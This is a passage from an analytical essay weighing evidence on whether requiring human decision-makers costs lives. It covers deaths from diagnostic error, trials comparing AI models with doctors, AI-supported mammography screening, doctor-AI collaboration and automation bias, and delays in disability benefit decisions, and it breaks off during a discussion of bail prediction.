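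The 371,000 also covers clinics and emergency departments, so it isn't directly comparable with the 22,165. For hospital inpatients alone, Newman-Toker and colleagues' method gives about 105,000 deaths, still nearly five times as many. Reviewers probably overlook some errors, because hospitals carry out few autopsies and a disease that nobody noticed won't be in the record. Kaveh Shojania, one of the sceptics, has estimated that in about 5% of deaths in American hospitals, doctors missed a diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. With some 700,000 hospital deaths a year, that comes to about 35,000.

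### Dying after an error, and dying of it

Most of these disputes arise because a patient can die after an error that didn't cause the death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods describe a patient with multiple organ failure who gets an antibiotic despite a known allergy and develops a rash. The doctors change the drug, and a week later the patient dies of organ failure. The error was avoidable, but avoiding it would probably not have saved the patient. Similarly, a doctor may find a lung cancer three months late that was already incurable when it should have been found.

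Diagnostic errors are much more common than deaths to which they contribute. *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (Axios, 2024) describes a study of nearly 2,500 patients at 29 academic hospitals who had died or gone into intensive care. About 23% had experienced a diagnostic error. Errors contributed to 6.6% of the deaths, according to *Harmful diagnostic errors common among hospitalized patients* (Healio, 2024), though those patients might have died without the error.

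To measure how many deaths diagnostic errors cause, researchers need to compare misdiagnosed patients with similar patients whose doctors made no error. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* makes a similar comparison among people admitted to hospital with conditions such as stroke. It treats an emergency department visit shortly before admission as a possible missed diagnosis. Of the patients with a possible error, 15.6% died within 30 days, compared with 14.8% of the others. So about 148 of every 156 deaths among patients with a possible error would have been expected without one.

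That comparison probably understates the harm. Many of the earlier visits were unrelated to the later illness (about four in ten for stroke, by the researchers' correction), and including them dilutes the difference. The comparison also leaves out patients who went home and died there, because they were never admitted. Thirty days is also too short for most late cancer diagnoses to prove fatal.

Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, raised the estimate of serious harms to about 909,000 a year to reflect a larger number of medical visits. Newman-Toker also answered doubts that the harms are preventable by pointing to heart attacks. Hospitals now miss only 1% to 2% of them, after new tests, standard procedures for chest pain and financial incentives, so diagnosis of other diseases could presumably improve too. Newman-Toker proposed testing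 whether deaths are preventable by changing something and seeing whether they fall. If they do, the deaths avoided were preventable. Hospitals could test the use of AI this way.

### How AI does without a doctor

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on written cases and compared it with hundreds of doctors. On 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. On five cases about how to manage a patient's care, the model's median score was 89%, while doctors using their ordinary reference sources scored 34%. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them, the model scored 97% and the doctors 74%, though with so few cases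 that difference could be due to chance.

Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, this time testing the full o1 model against two senior physicians. All three listed possible diagnoses from the information available at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and they could seldom guess. The table gives the share of patients for whom the model and each physician listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

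| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician when they arrived, and two more by the time they were admitted. The physicians corrected many of their early errors as more information came in, so a wrong first diagnosis often does no lasting harm, although it can when a patient needs treatment within hours.

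On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than the doctors did. This is the model's weakest result and the one most relevant to the 371,000 deaths, which come from dangerous diseases of this kind.

The model also worked only from text, without examining patients, looking at scans or noticing how distressed a patient was. The study did not test whether it could decide whom to treat first and whom to send home, as emergency physicians must. Peter Brodeur warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could name the right disease and still suggest needless tests that put the patient at risk. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), had a bolder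 title than the version in Science.

However, the scores in the table are probably too low for the best models of late 2026, because o1-preview dates from September 2024 and several generations of much stronger models have followed it. Models were already improving quickly before then, with OpenAI's older GPT-4 finding the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 73% of the same 70 journal cases and o1-preview in 89%. But models may not have improved as much at every task, since o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the diagnoses that doctors must not miss.

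### Cancers found in Sweden

Accuracy on old records can't show whether patients end up healthier. MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, provides better evidence on that. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in the Lancet.

In the standard procedure, which the trial used for half of its 105,934 women, two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms,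 according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have made the woman ill. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 women in two groups of about 53,000 each. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI is no worse than the standard procedure, and it did. The difference of 11 women could be due to chance, though the AI group also had 21% fewer large tumours among its interval cancers.

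The MASAI trial is good evidence against one requirement for human decision-makers, that two radiologists read every scan. For most of the women, using only one radiologist did no detectable harm and freed scarce specialists for other work. The trial doesn't support removing both radiologists, because at least one read every scan. Its results also cover only cancers, not deaths.

### From errors to deaths

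The cost-in-lives argument often runs together three quantities: the errors that doctors make, the errors that AI would avoid, and the deaths that avoiding those errors would prevent. A formula keeps them apart:

deaths prevented = E × a × d

E is the number of errors, a is the share of them that AI would avoid, and d is the number of deaths prevented per error avoided.

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that doctors miss 2.59 million cases of dangerous disease a year, which can serve as E. For a, suppose that AI does as well everywhere as o1 did when patients arrived in Boston. The better physician missed 34 patients there and o1 missed 25, a reduction of about a quarter. On that assumption AI would avoid about 650,000 errors a year. (At admission the reduction was only two out of 16, so a quarter may be generous for o1, though perhaps not for its successors.)

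The result then depends on d. Newman-Toker and colleagues' totals imply about 14 deaths per 100 errors, which would mean AI prevents about 93,000 deaths a year. The comparison of emergency patients suggests 0.7 deaths per 100 errors, or about 4,500 deaths prevented. The higher number probably includes many people who would have died anyway, and the lower one leaves out slow deaths and deaths at home, so the truth is likely somewhere in between. Both calculations assume the same accuracy for AI, so the twentyfold gap comes entirely from uncertainty about how often a missed diagnosis kills.

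Both estimates apply only if AI makes every diagnosis in the country. If it made a tenth of them, it would prevent 450 to 9,300 deaths a year. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Americans make more than a billion medical visits a year. If AI's false alarms led to one extra risky test for every 1,000 visits, and one in 1,000 of those tests killed the patient, about 1,000 people a year would die, offsetting more than a fifth of the 4,500 lives saved in the lower estimate.

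A law that requires a doctor to make the diagnosis still allows the doctor to consult AI. If AI alone would save more lives than doctors using AI, the law accounts for only that difference, not all the remaining deaths.

### Where there is no doctor

Without AI, some people would get no diagnosis at all. Newman-Toker thinks error rates in many poorer countries are much higher than in the United States, if only because people often lack health care and basic tests. Worldwide, there could easily be tens of millions of serious harms a year, many of them from delays before patients reach a clinic. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from American figures, and no one has good data.

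Even children who reach a clinic often get the wrong diagnosis. *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* compares the diagnoses given to 881 young children with the causes of death established after they died, using data from a research network in Africa and South Asia. The two differed in 39.5% of cases. Major errors were most common in meningitis and encephalitis (63%) and much rarer in malaria (13%), for which there is a cheap blood test.

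Where there is no doctor, AI can save lives even if it is less accurate than a doctor. Suppose that 200 children a year in a remote district would die of pneumonia without treatment, and that antibiotics would save three quarters of those who got them in time. A doctor who recognised 80% of the cases would save 120 children, and an AI system that recognised 60% would save 90. Replacing a doctor with the AI would therefore lead to 30 more deaths a year. But if the district has no doctor, a rule that only doctors may diagnose and prescribe would lead to 90 more deaths a year than letting the AI do it.

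The Boston results can't show whether a real system would reach even 60%, because o1 worked from hospital records that staff had filled with observations and test results, and a parent with a phone can supply much less. Saving the 90 lives also depends on getting medicine to the children, so lifting the rule would save nobody if the district has no antibiotics.

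## Does requiring a person to approve the machine's decision help or harm?

Where there are enough doctors, few people propose banning AI or leaving it to work alone. The usual proposal is that the machine suggests a diagnosis and a doctor has to approve it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, points out that recent results contradict the assumption that makes this arrangement seem safest, which is that two opinions should be better than one. The article calls this assumption "the fundamental theorem of informatics".

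### When an override helps

An approver changes the result only by overriding the machine, which means replacing its decision with a different one. If the doctor agrees with the machine, or disagrees but gives way, the patient gets the diagnosis that the machine would have given anyway. So the effect of an approval rule on accuracy is a subtraction:

change in correct decisions = overrides that fix an error − overrides that spoil a correct decision

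Suppose a machine correctly diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor working alone would correctly diagnose 850. Both are correct for 800 patients, only the machine for 100, only the doctor for 50, and neither for the remaining 50.

It then matters for 150 patients whether the doctor's or the machine's diagnosis is used. Suppose the doctor overrides the machine for 60 of them and is right in 20 of those cases. The overrides help 20 patients and harm 40, so the number of correct diagnoses falls from 900 to 880. If the doctor is instead right in 40 of the 60 cases, the number rises from 900 to 920.

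In the second version, the doctor is better at judging when to overrule the machine but no better at diagnosis, and would still get 850 right working alone. A doctor who overruled the machine on 60 of the 150 patients at random would be right about 20 of them, because the doctor is right in a third of these disagreements. To break even, the doctor has to be right in half of the overrides. A less accurate person can therefore improve on a more accurate machine, but only by being fairly good at spotting its mistakes.

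Improving on a machine's decisions also gets harder as the machine gets more accurate, and habits of checking that once made sense can start to do harm. If the machine is right about 980 of 1,000 patients, it makes only 20 errors. A doctor who still overrides it 60 times will replace at least 40 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, even if she catches every error.

However, lower accuracy does not always mean more harm. If the 20 good overrides caught heart attacks and the 40 bad ones each led to a needless night in hospital, patients would be better off with the less accurate arrangement. Most of the studies below report accuracy or a score, so they cannot rule this out.

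### Formulas and broken legs

Psychologists debated this question long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared how well clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes, such as which students would do well in training and which prisoners would reoffend. In nearly all of about 20 studies, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

Meehl accepted that there would be exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that clinicians who are allowed to override a formula find too many such exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula.

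Dawes concluded that professionals act unethically when they prefer their own judgment to a method they know is more accurate, because other people suffer from the extra mistakes. This is very close to the argument that insisting on human decision-makers leads to more deaths, and Dawes applied it to formulas that anyone could work out by hand.

Those formulas used only a handful of facts, so a clinician in the room often knew something that the formula left out. The same is true of an AI system that works only from text. A doctor who can see that a patient is grey and sweating has information the system lacks, and a good reason to overrule it.

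### Experiments on people and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what an approval rule requires.

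On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54.

One set of experiments shows the split by changing the task while keeping the AI's accuracy, the interface and the pool of participants the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. With hotel reviews, people did hardly better than guessing, so they had little basis for overruling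 the AI.

The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by luck in any single experiment, and the combination is then compared with that higher score. This may explain part of the average loss, but probably not a gap as wide as 0.54.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers, and checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. By October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the shortfall is less certain than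 the gain. Still, the earlier analysis found the same pattern in almost entirely different papers.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, and that clinicians did better when they considered its output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. On this evidence, having a doctor approve the AI's decision wasted effort in the average study but did not clearly make the diagnosis worse.

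### The case for leaving the doctor out

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues argued for the stronger conclusion that keeping humans in the loop to correct AI "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They think AI already rivals or beats doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

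One of their examples is OpenAI's o3, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Another is chess, where teams of people and computers were once the strongest players, but computers alone had overtaken them by 2017. Chess is a weak precedent because the computer has complete information about the game, while a doctor who examines the patient may have information that the machine never gets.

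epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. It also sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That is fair, given how fast the models have improved. But the article relies on the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, most of which used even older AI. The update with generative AI, published two months after the article, supports its argument better than the evidence it cites.

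Two of the four authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which offers care through AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Patients may not want that, but their preference doesn't show whether a doctor's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate.

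The physician Sumant Ranji gives a better reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objecting that the studies measure steps in care, such as diagnosis, and that doing a step better does not always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. The objection applies equally to studies in which doctors and AI do well together, since hardly any of those followed patients long enough to see who recovered.

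### Trials with doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial that raised the most doubts about doctors working with AI. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, only slightly more than the 74% scored by physicians without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some of the same researchers suspected that the doctors hadn't known how to use the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 long instructions to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and criticise both. Seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases. The AI gave its opinion first in one group, and the doctor went first in the other.

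Two trials in rheumatology also compared people using AI with the AI alone. The larger, described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three difficult cases. Half the physicians could use Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. The table shows the main results alongside the two tasks from the 2024 meta-analysis.

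| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Written cases, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Written cases, adapted GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Written cases, adapted GPT-4, doctor first | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| Rheumatology, Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The scores for ordinary GPT-4 are medians and those for the adapted version are averages, but both trials used the same cases and marking scheme.

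Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it. They had only 30 answers from the AI to mark, so they could easily have missed a gap of a few points. The gap they measured was small. If the scores were rates of correct diagnosis, banning AI would lead to 12 more errors per 100 patients than using the AI alone, while requiring a doctor's approval would lead to two or five more, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. With ordinary GPT-4, the ban would lead to 18 extra errors and the approval rule to 16. How much harm an approval rule does therefore depends a great deal on how the doctor and the AI work together, which statutes seldom specify.

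When the doctor went first, seeing the AI's opinion improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. The doctor's answers also influenced the AI, and when the AI repeats the doctor's diagnoses, it gives the doctor nothing to reconsider. In a sample of cases where the AI went first, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses only 3% of the time. When it had already seen the doctor's answers, this rose to 48%, even though it was told to ignore them.

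Doctors can nevertheless help a machine make better diagnoses. In a 2025 Lancet Digital Health study, researchers gave five language models 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, first alone and then with physicians' lists of possible diagnoses. Lists pooled from several physicians made the models more accurate, but a single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. This is good evidence for collecting several opinions before the machine answers, but weaker evidence for having one doctor approve the answer afterwards.

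In the Prof. Valmed trial, physicians with AI took an average of 94 seconds a case, compared with 206 for those without it, and were no more accurate. The time saved is still useful in a clinic with a waiting list. In a smaller trial in the same specialty, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students using a language model did better than both the students without it and the model alone, but took longer, at 505 seconds a case instead of 287. The two trials used different tools and different people, so comparing them doesn't show whether the students did better because they spent more time thinking.

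There are too few trials like these to average with any confidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only two they could pool on diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that doctors with AI were right 1.59 times as often as doctors without it, but the margin of error ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether AI helped or harmed accuracy.

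### Distrust, over-reliance and loss of skill

A doctor who distrusts the machine may do worse than the machine would alone. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which about three quarters of studies found that people rejected an algorithm's advice even after learning it was more accurate, with experts the most resistant. In the worked example, distrust accounts for the 40 correct diagnoses that the doctor overrides.

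Over-reliance means accepting the machine's answer when it is wrong. A doctor who approves everything leaves the machine's accuracy unchanged, so over-reliance alone cannot make the pair less accurate than the machine, but it can make them less accurate than the doctor working alone. It also makes the approval rule useless, since the hospital pays for a check that catches no errors and may take more risks because it believes somebody is checking.

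*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who got the flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

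Those figures are bad, but the physicians did catch some errors. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians still got about 62% of those cases right. If each error put the wrong disease at the top of the list, the machine alone would have got none of them right. The trial also used a machine that was wrong half the time. With a machine wrong once in 50 cases, doctors would have far fewer errors to catch and might well be less alert to them.

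Emanuel and colleagues stress distrust, but researchers saw substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance among the physicians using Prof. Valmed. Those physicians' average confidence in their diagnoses was 57%, though only 33% of the diagnoses were right. Distrust is also not the only possible reason doctors got so little from ordinary GPT-4. Most of the benefit appeared when researchers changed how the doctors and the model exchanged opinions, which suggests that poor use had been a large part of the problem.

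Loss of skill develops more slowly. Doctors who let a machine do a task get less practice at it, and so become worse at judging when the machine is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of them before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study only compared two periods, differences between the patients might explain some of the fall.

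Doctors find more adenomas while the same technology is switched on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share found to have at least one from 40.4% to 54.8%. So loss of skill is a poor reason to forgo the AI, but it is a serious problem for a rule that relies on the doctor as a safeguard. Approving a machine's findings doesn't give doctors the same practice as making their own, so over several years an approval rule could wear down the expertise it depends on.

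### Checking some decisions instead of all

If doctors are better than the machine at some cases and worse at others, a hospital could ask them to decide only the first group. Suppose the earlier machine, which is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, also gives a confidence score with each decision. It marks 200 cases as doubtful and gets 120 of those and 780 of the other 800 right. The doctor would get 140 of the doubtful cases and 710 of the rest right. If the doctor decides the doubtful cases and the machine decides the rest, they get 920 right, and the doctor decides only a fifth of the cases.

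The arrangement depends on the machine reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. It would still be wrong about 20 patients while reporting high confidence, and no doctor would look at them.

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, tested a cautious version, in which the AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a scan. Sánchez reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and that both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

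Some systems go further and decline to answer when they are unsure. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses one, used in an online urgent-care service, that gave no recommendation in 21% of cases. The essay treats this as a limitation, which it is for a product meant to replace doctors, but it is useful in a system that shares work with them, provided that the cases it declines are the ones it would have got wrong. The study of the system did not discuss what made it unsure.

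Some evidence also comes from machines that decide alone. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system checked photographs of the retina for damage from the disease, with no specialist reviewing the images at the clinic. It detected 87.2% of those who had the damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, which met the American regulator's targets. An eye doctor can correct a false alarm when the patient comes in, but a miss is harder to correct because a patient with a clear result has no reason to go.

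Other designs keep the doctor on every case but direct the doctor's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Some saw a note on how accurate ChatGPT generally was and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on how three other language models rated its accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone.

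Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether doctors diagnose better when told who is responsible. They divided 96 physicians in China into four groups and gave them all advice from the same model. Telling doctors that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis had no effect, with 59.6% right compared with 59.2% in a control group. Telling them that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers may have made them worse, at 49.6%. Reminding them of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed raised the figure to 71.7%. With 24 doctors in each group these numbers are rough, but they are consistent with the fact that a doctor's attention can change the decision only when the doctor and the AI disagree. They are also evidence against a common argument for approval rules, that making one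 person fully responsible will make that person careful.

In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results when people and AI did separate parts of a task than when both did the whole task. They warn that other differences between the experiments might explain this. Only three experiments in their 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

A law that requires a person to approve each decision allows traffic lights and reminders, but it forbids a machine from settling the clear cases by itself, even where doctors would make those decisions worse. A legislature worried about unseen errors could require hospitals to have doctors recheck a random sample of the machine's decisions. In the example above, rechecking 40 of the 800 clear cases would turn up about one error on average, and a rising number would be an early warning. Hospitals have needed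 such a warning before. Sánchez describes a sepsis alarm that was already in clinical use when outside researchers measured how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

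## What do slow and inconsistent officials cost, and what happened when offices automated?

Between October 2007 and September 2019, 109,725 Americans died while waiting for a final decision on an appeal for disability benefits. The count comes from *Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It can't show that the waiting caused any of these deaths, though people who want machines to replace slow officials could use it as a powerful slogan.

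### Dying during the wait, and dying of it

An examiner in a state office makes the first decision on a claim. An applicant who is denied can ask a second examiner to review the claim, then request a hearing before a judge, and finally go to an appeals council. Among people who appealed, the median wait from application to final decision was 561 days for claims filed in fiscal year 2010 and 839 days for those filed in 2015.

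GAO had no information on why the applicants died. They had applied because they were too ill or injured to work, so many of them would have died over those years whatever the office did. Government actuaries found that people waiting for a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population of the same age and sex. But recently approved applicants died at almost four times the rate of those still waiting (3.56% a year compared with 0.92%), because examiners recognise the sickest applicants first, which leaves somewhat healthier people in the queue.

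If the people waiting had been as healthy as the general population, about 44,000 of the 109,725 would still have died. The other 66,000 or so are a rough upper limit on the deaths that waiting could have caused. The real number is probably far lower, because illness accounts for most of the difference. About half of the appeals failed, so a faster decision would not have brought those applicants any payments.

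A better approach is to ask how the money affects people's health. Gelber, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives*, estimated that an extra $1,000 a year prevents 18 to 35 deaths a year per 10,000 poorer recipients. They found no reliable effect among richer ones. Yet Black, French and colleagues, in *The effect of disability insurance receipt on mortality*, found that winning an appeal raised the chance of dying within ten years by 2.8 percentage points for applicants whom some judges would approve and others would refuse. The two studies cover different people, so both may be right. Neither measures the effect of getting the same money late, which is what delay usually means for successful applicants because the agency can pay arrears.

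The financial harm is easier to establish. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect of waiting by using the random assignment of applicants to faster or slower examiners. Waiting an extra 2.1 months for the first decision reduced applicants' later earnings by $178 a year, or 5.1%, and made them less likely to work at all. People who spend months proving that they can't work presumably find it harder to go back. The average wait grew by 98 days between 2019 and 2023, which would cost each applicant about $270 a year if the effect is proportional.

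Bankruptcies are weaker evidence. GAO counted about 48,000 people who went bankrupt during an appeal between 2014 and 2019, but another 45,000 went bankrupt before they applied and 90,000 after their final decision.

### Too few people, or people at all?

The argument that requiring human decisions leads to deaths also holds only if that requirement causes the delay. The Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025), an audit of the state offices that decide claims for the agency, points to a different cause.

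| Fiscal year | Average days to first decision | Claims received | Claims pending | Experienced examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | 2.28 million | 573,000 | 6,266 |
| 2021 | 166 | 1.92 million | 694,000 | 5,981 |
| 2023 | 219 | 2.16 million | 1,125,000 | 5,594 |
| 2024 | 238 | 2.29 million | 1,176,000 | 6,072 |

People made the decisions in both 2019 and 2023, so relying on people can't explain why the wait nearly doubled while the number of claims fell. The offices were losing about a fifth of their examiners every year. New examiners need about two years to reach full speed, and experienced ones have to stop work to train them. Output per year of staff time fell by 21%. If it had stayed at the 2019 level, the offices could have made roughly 2.4 million decisions in 2023, more than the number of claims they received. Vermont, which had improved examiners' pay and career prospects,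 lost fewer than 5% of them a year, while Montana lost 45%.

Advocates of automation can fairly reply that examiners resign, and that a system that needs thousands of them will break down whenever politicians underfund it. Automation should therefore be compared with offices as they actually run, not as they would run with a generous budget. But automation costs money too, and where hiring more examiners would clear the queue, the requirement for a human decision causes only the delay that would remain after hiring.

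The queue has shortened since 2024 with people still making the decisions. Figures that the Social Security Administration sent to a senator show that first decisions took an average of 195 days between October 2025 and April 2026, down from 230 in the same months two years earlier. In *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026), the agency credits examiners with clearing 13% more cases a week and says that giving them more authority to decide has sped up over 150,000 cases. Pending cases have so far fallen, although the Social Security Advisory Board (2025) had cited a projection that they would rise by 249% between 2023 and 2033 if the number of examiners stayed the same.

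Some of the improvement may come from people giving up. The Center for American Progress' *The Social Security Administration Is Bleeding Staff* notes that fewer people are applying, and that applications have often dropped in the past when waits grew or offices closed. Appeal hearings took an average of 266 days in those seven months, 91 fewer than two years earlier, but that average covers only finished cases. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of people waiting for a hearing grew by 73,000 in about a year, to nearly 344,000, while the agency lost 13% of its judges.

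### The luck of the judge

A well-staffed office can still treat similar people differently. Asylum is the best-known example. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American immigration judges who heard applicants of the same nationality in the same building. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%.

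Such a gap sets a minimum number of mistakes, even if nobody knows which judge was right. Suppose each judge hears 100 Colombians, and the two groups have equally good cases. The lenient judge grants 88 claims and the strict one grants 5. If 50 people in each group deserve asylum, the lenient judge has granted at least 38 claims too many and the strict one at least 45 too few, so at least 83 of the 200 decisions are wrong. A different number of deserving applicants would change each judge's share of the errors, but the total would never be less than 83. For someone who faces persecution at home, a wrong refusal could be fatal.

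Software that treated every applicant the same would remove luck but not necessarily errors, because a program that refused everybody would also be consistent. To show that a machine decides better, researchers have to check its decisions against what happened afterwards, which is easier for bail than for asylum.

### Bail, and the people whom judges jailed

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, judges must base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program to make that prediction from the charge, the criminal record and other facts that judges also had. Their main data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

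Researchers can see how defendants behaved only if a judge released them, so nobody knows whether those in jail would have come to court. In the detailed working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) dealt with part of this problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random. Strict judges therefore see a similar mix of defendants to lenient judges but jail more of them. Lenient judges release many people, and researchers can see how those people behaved. If strict judges ranked defendants correctly by risk, the additional people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released.

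Strict judges jailed additional people from every level of risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the others had a jailing rate 13 percentage points higher and reduced crime by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the jailing rate only 6.3 points.

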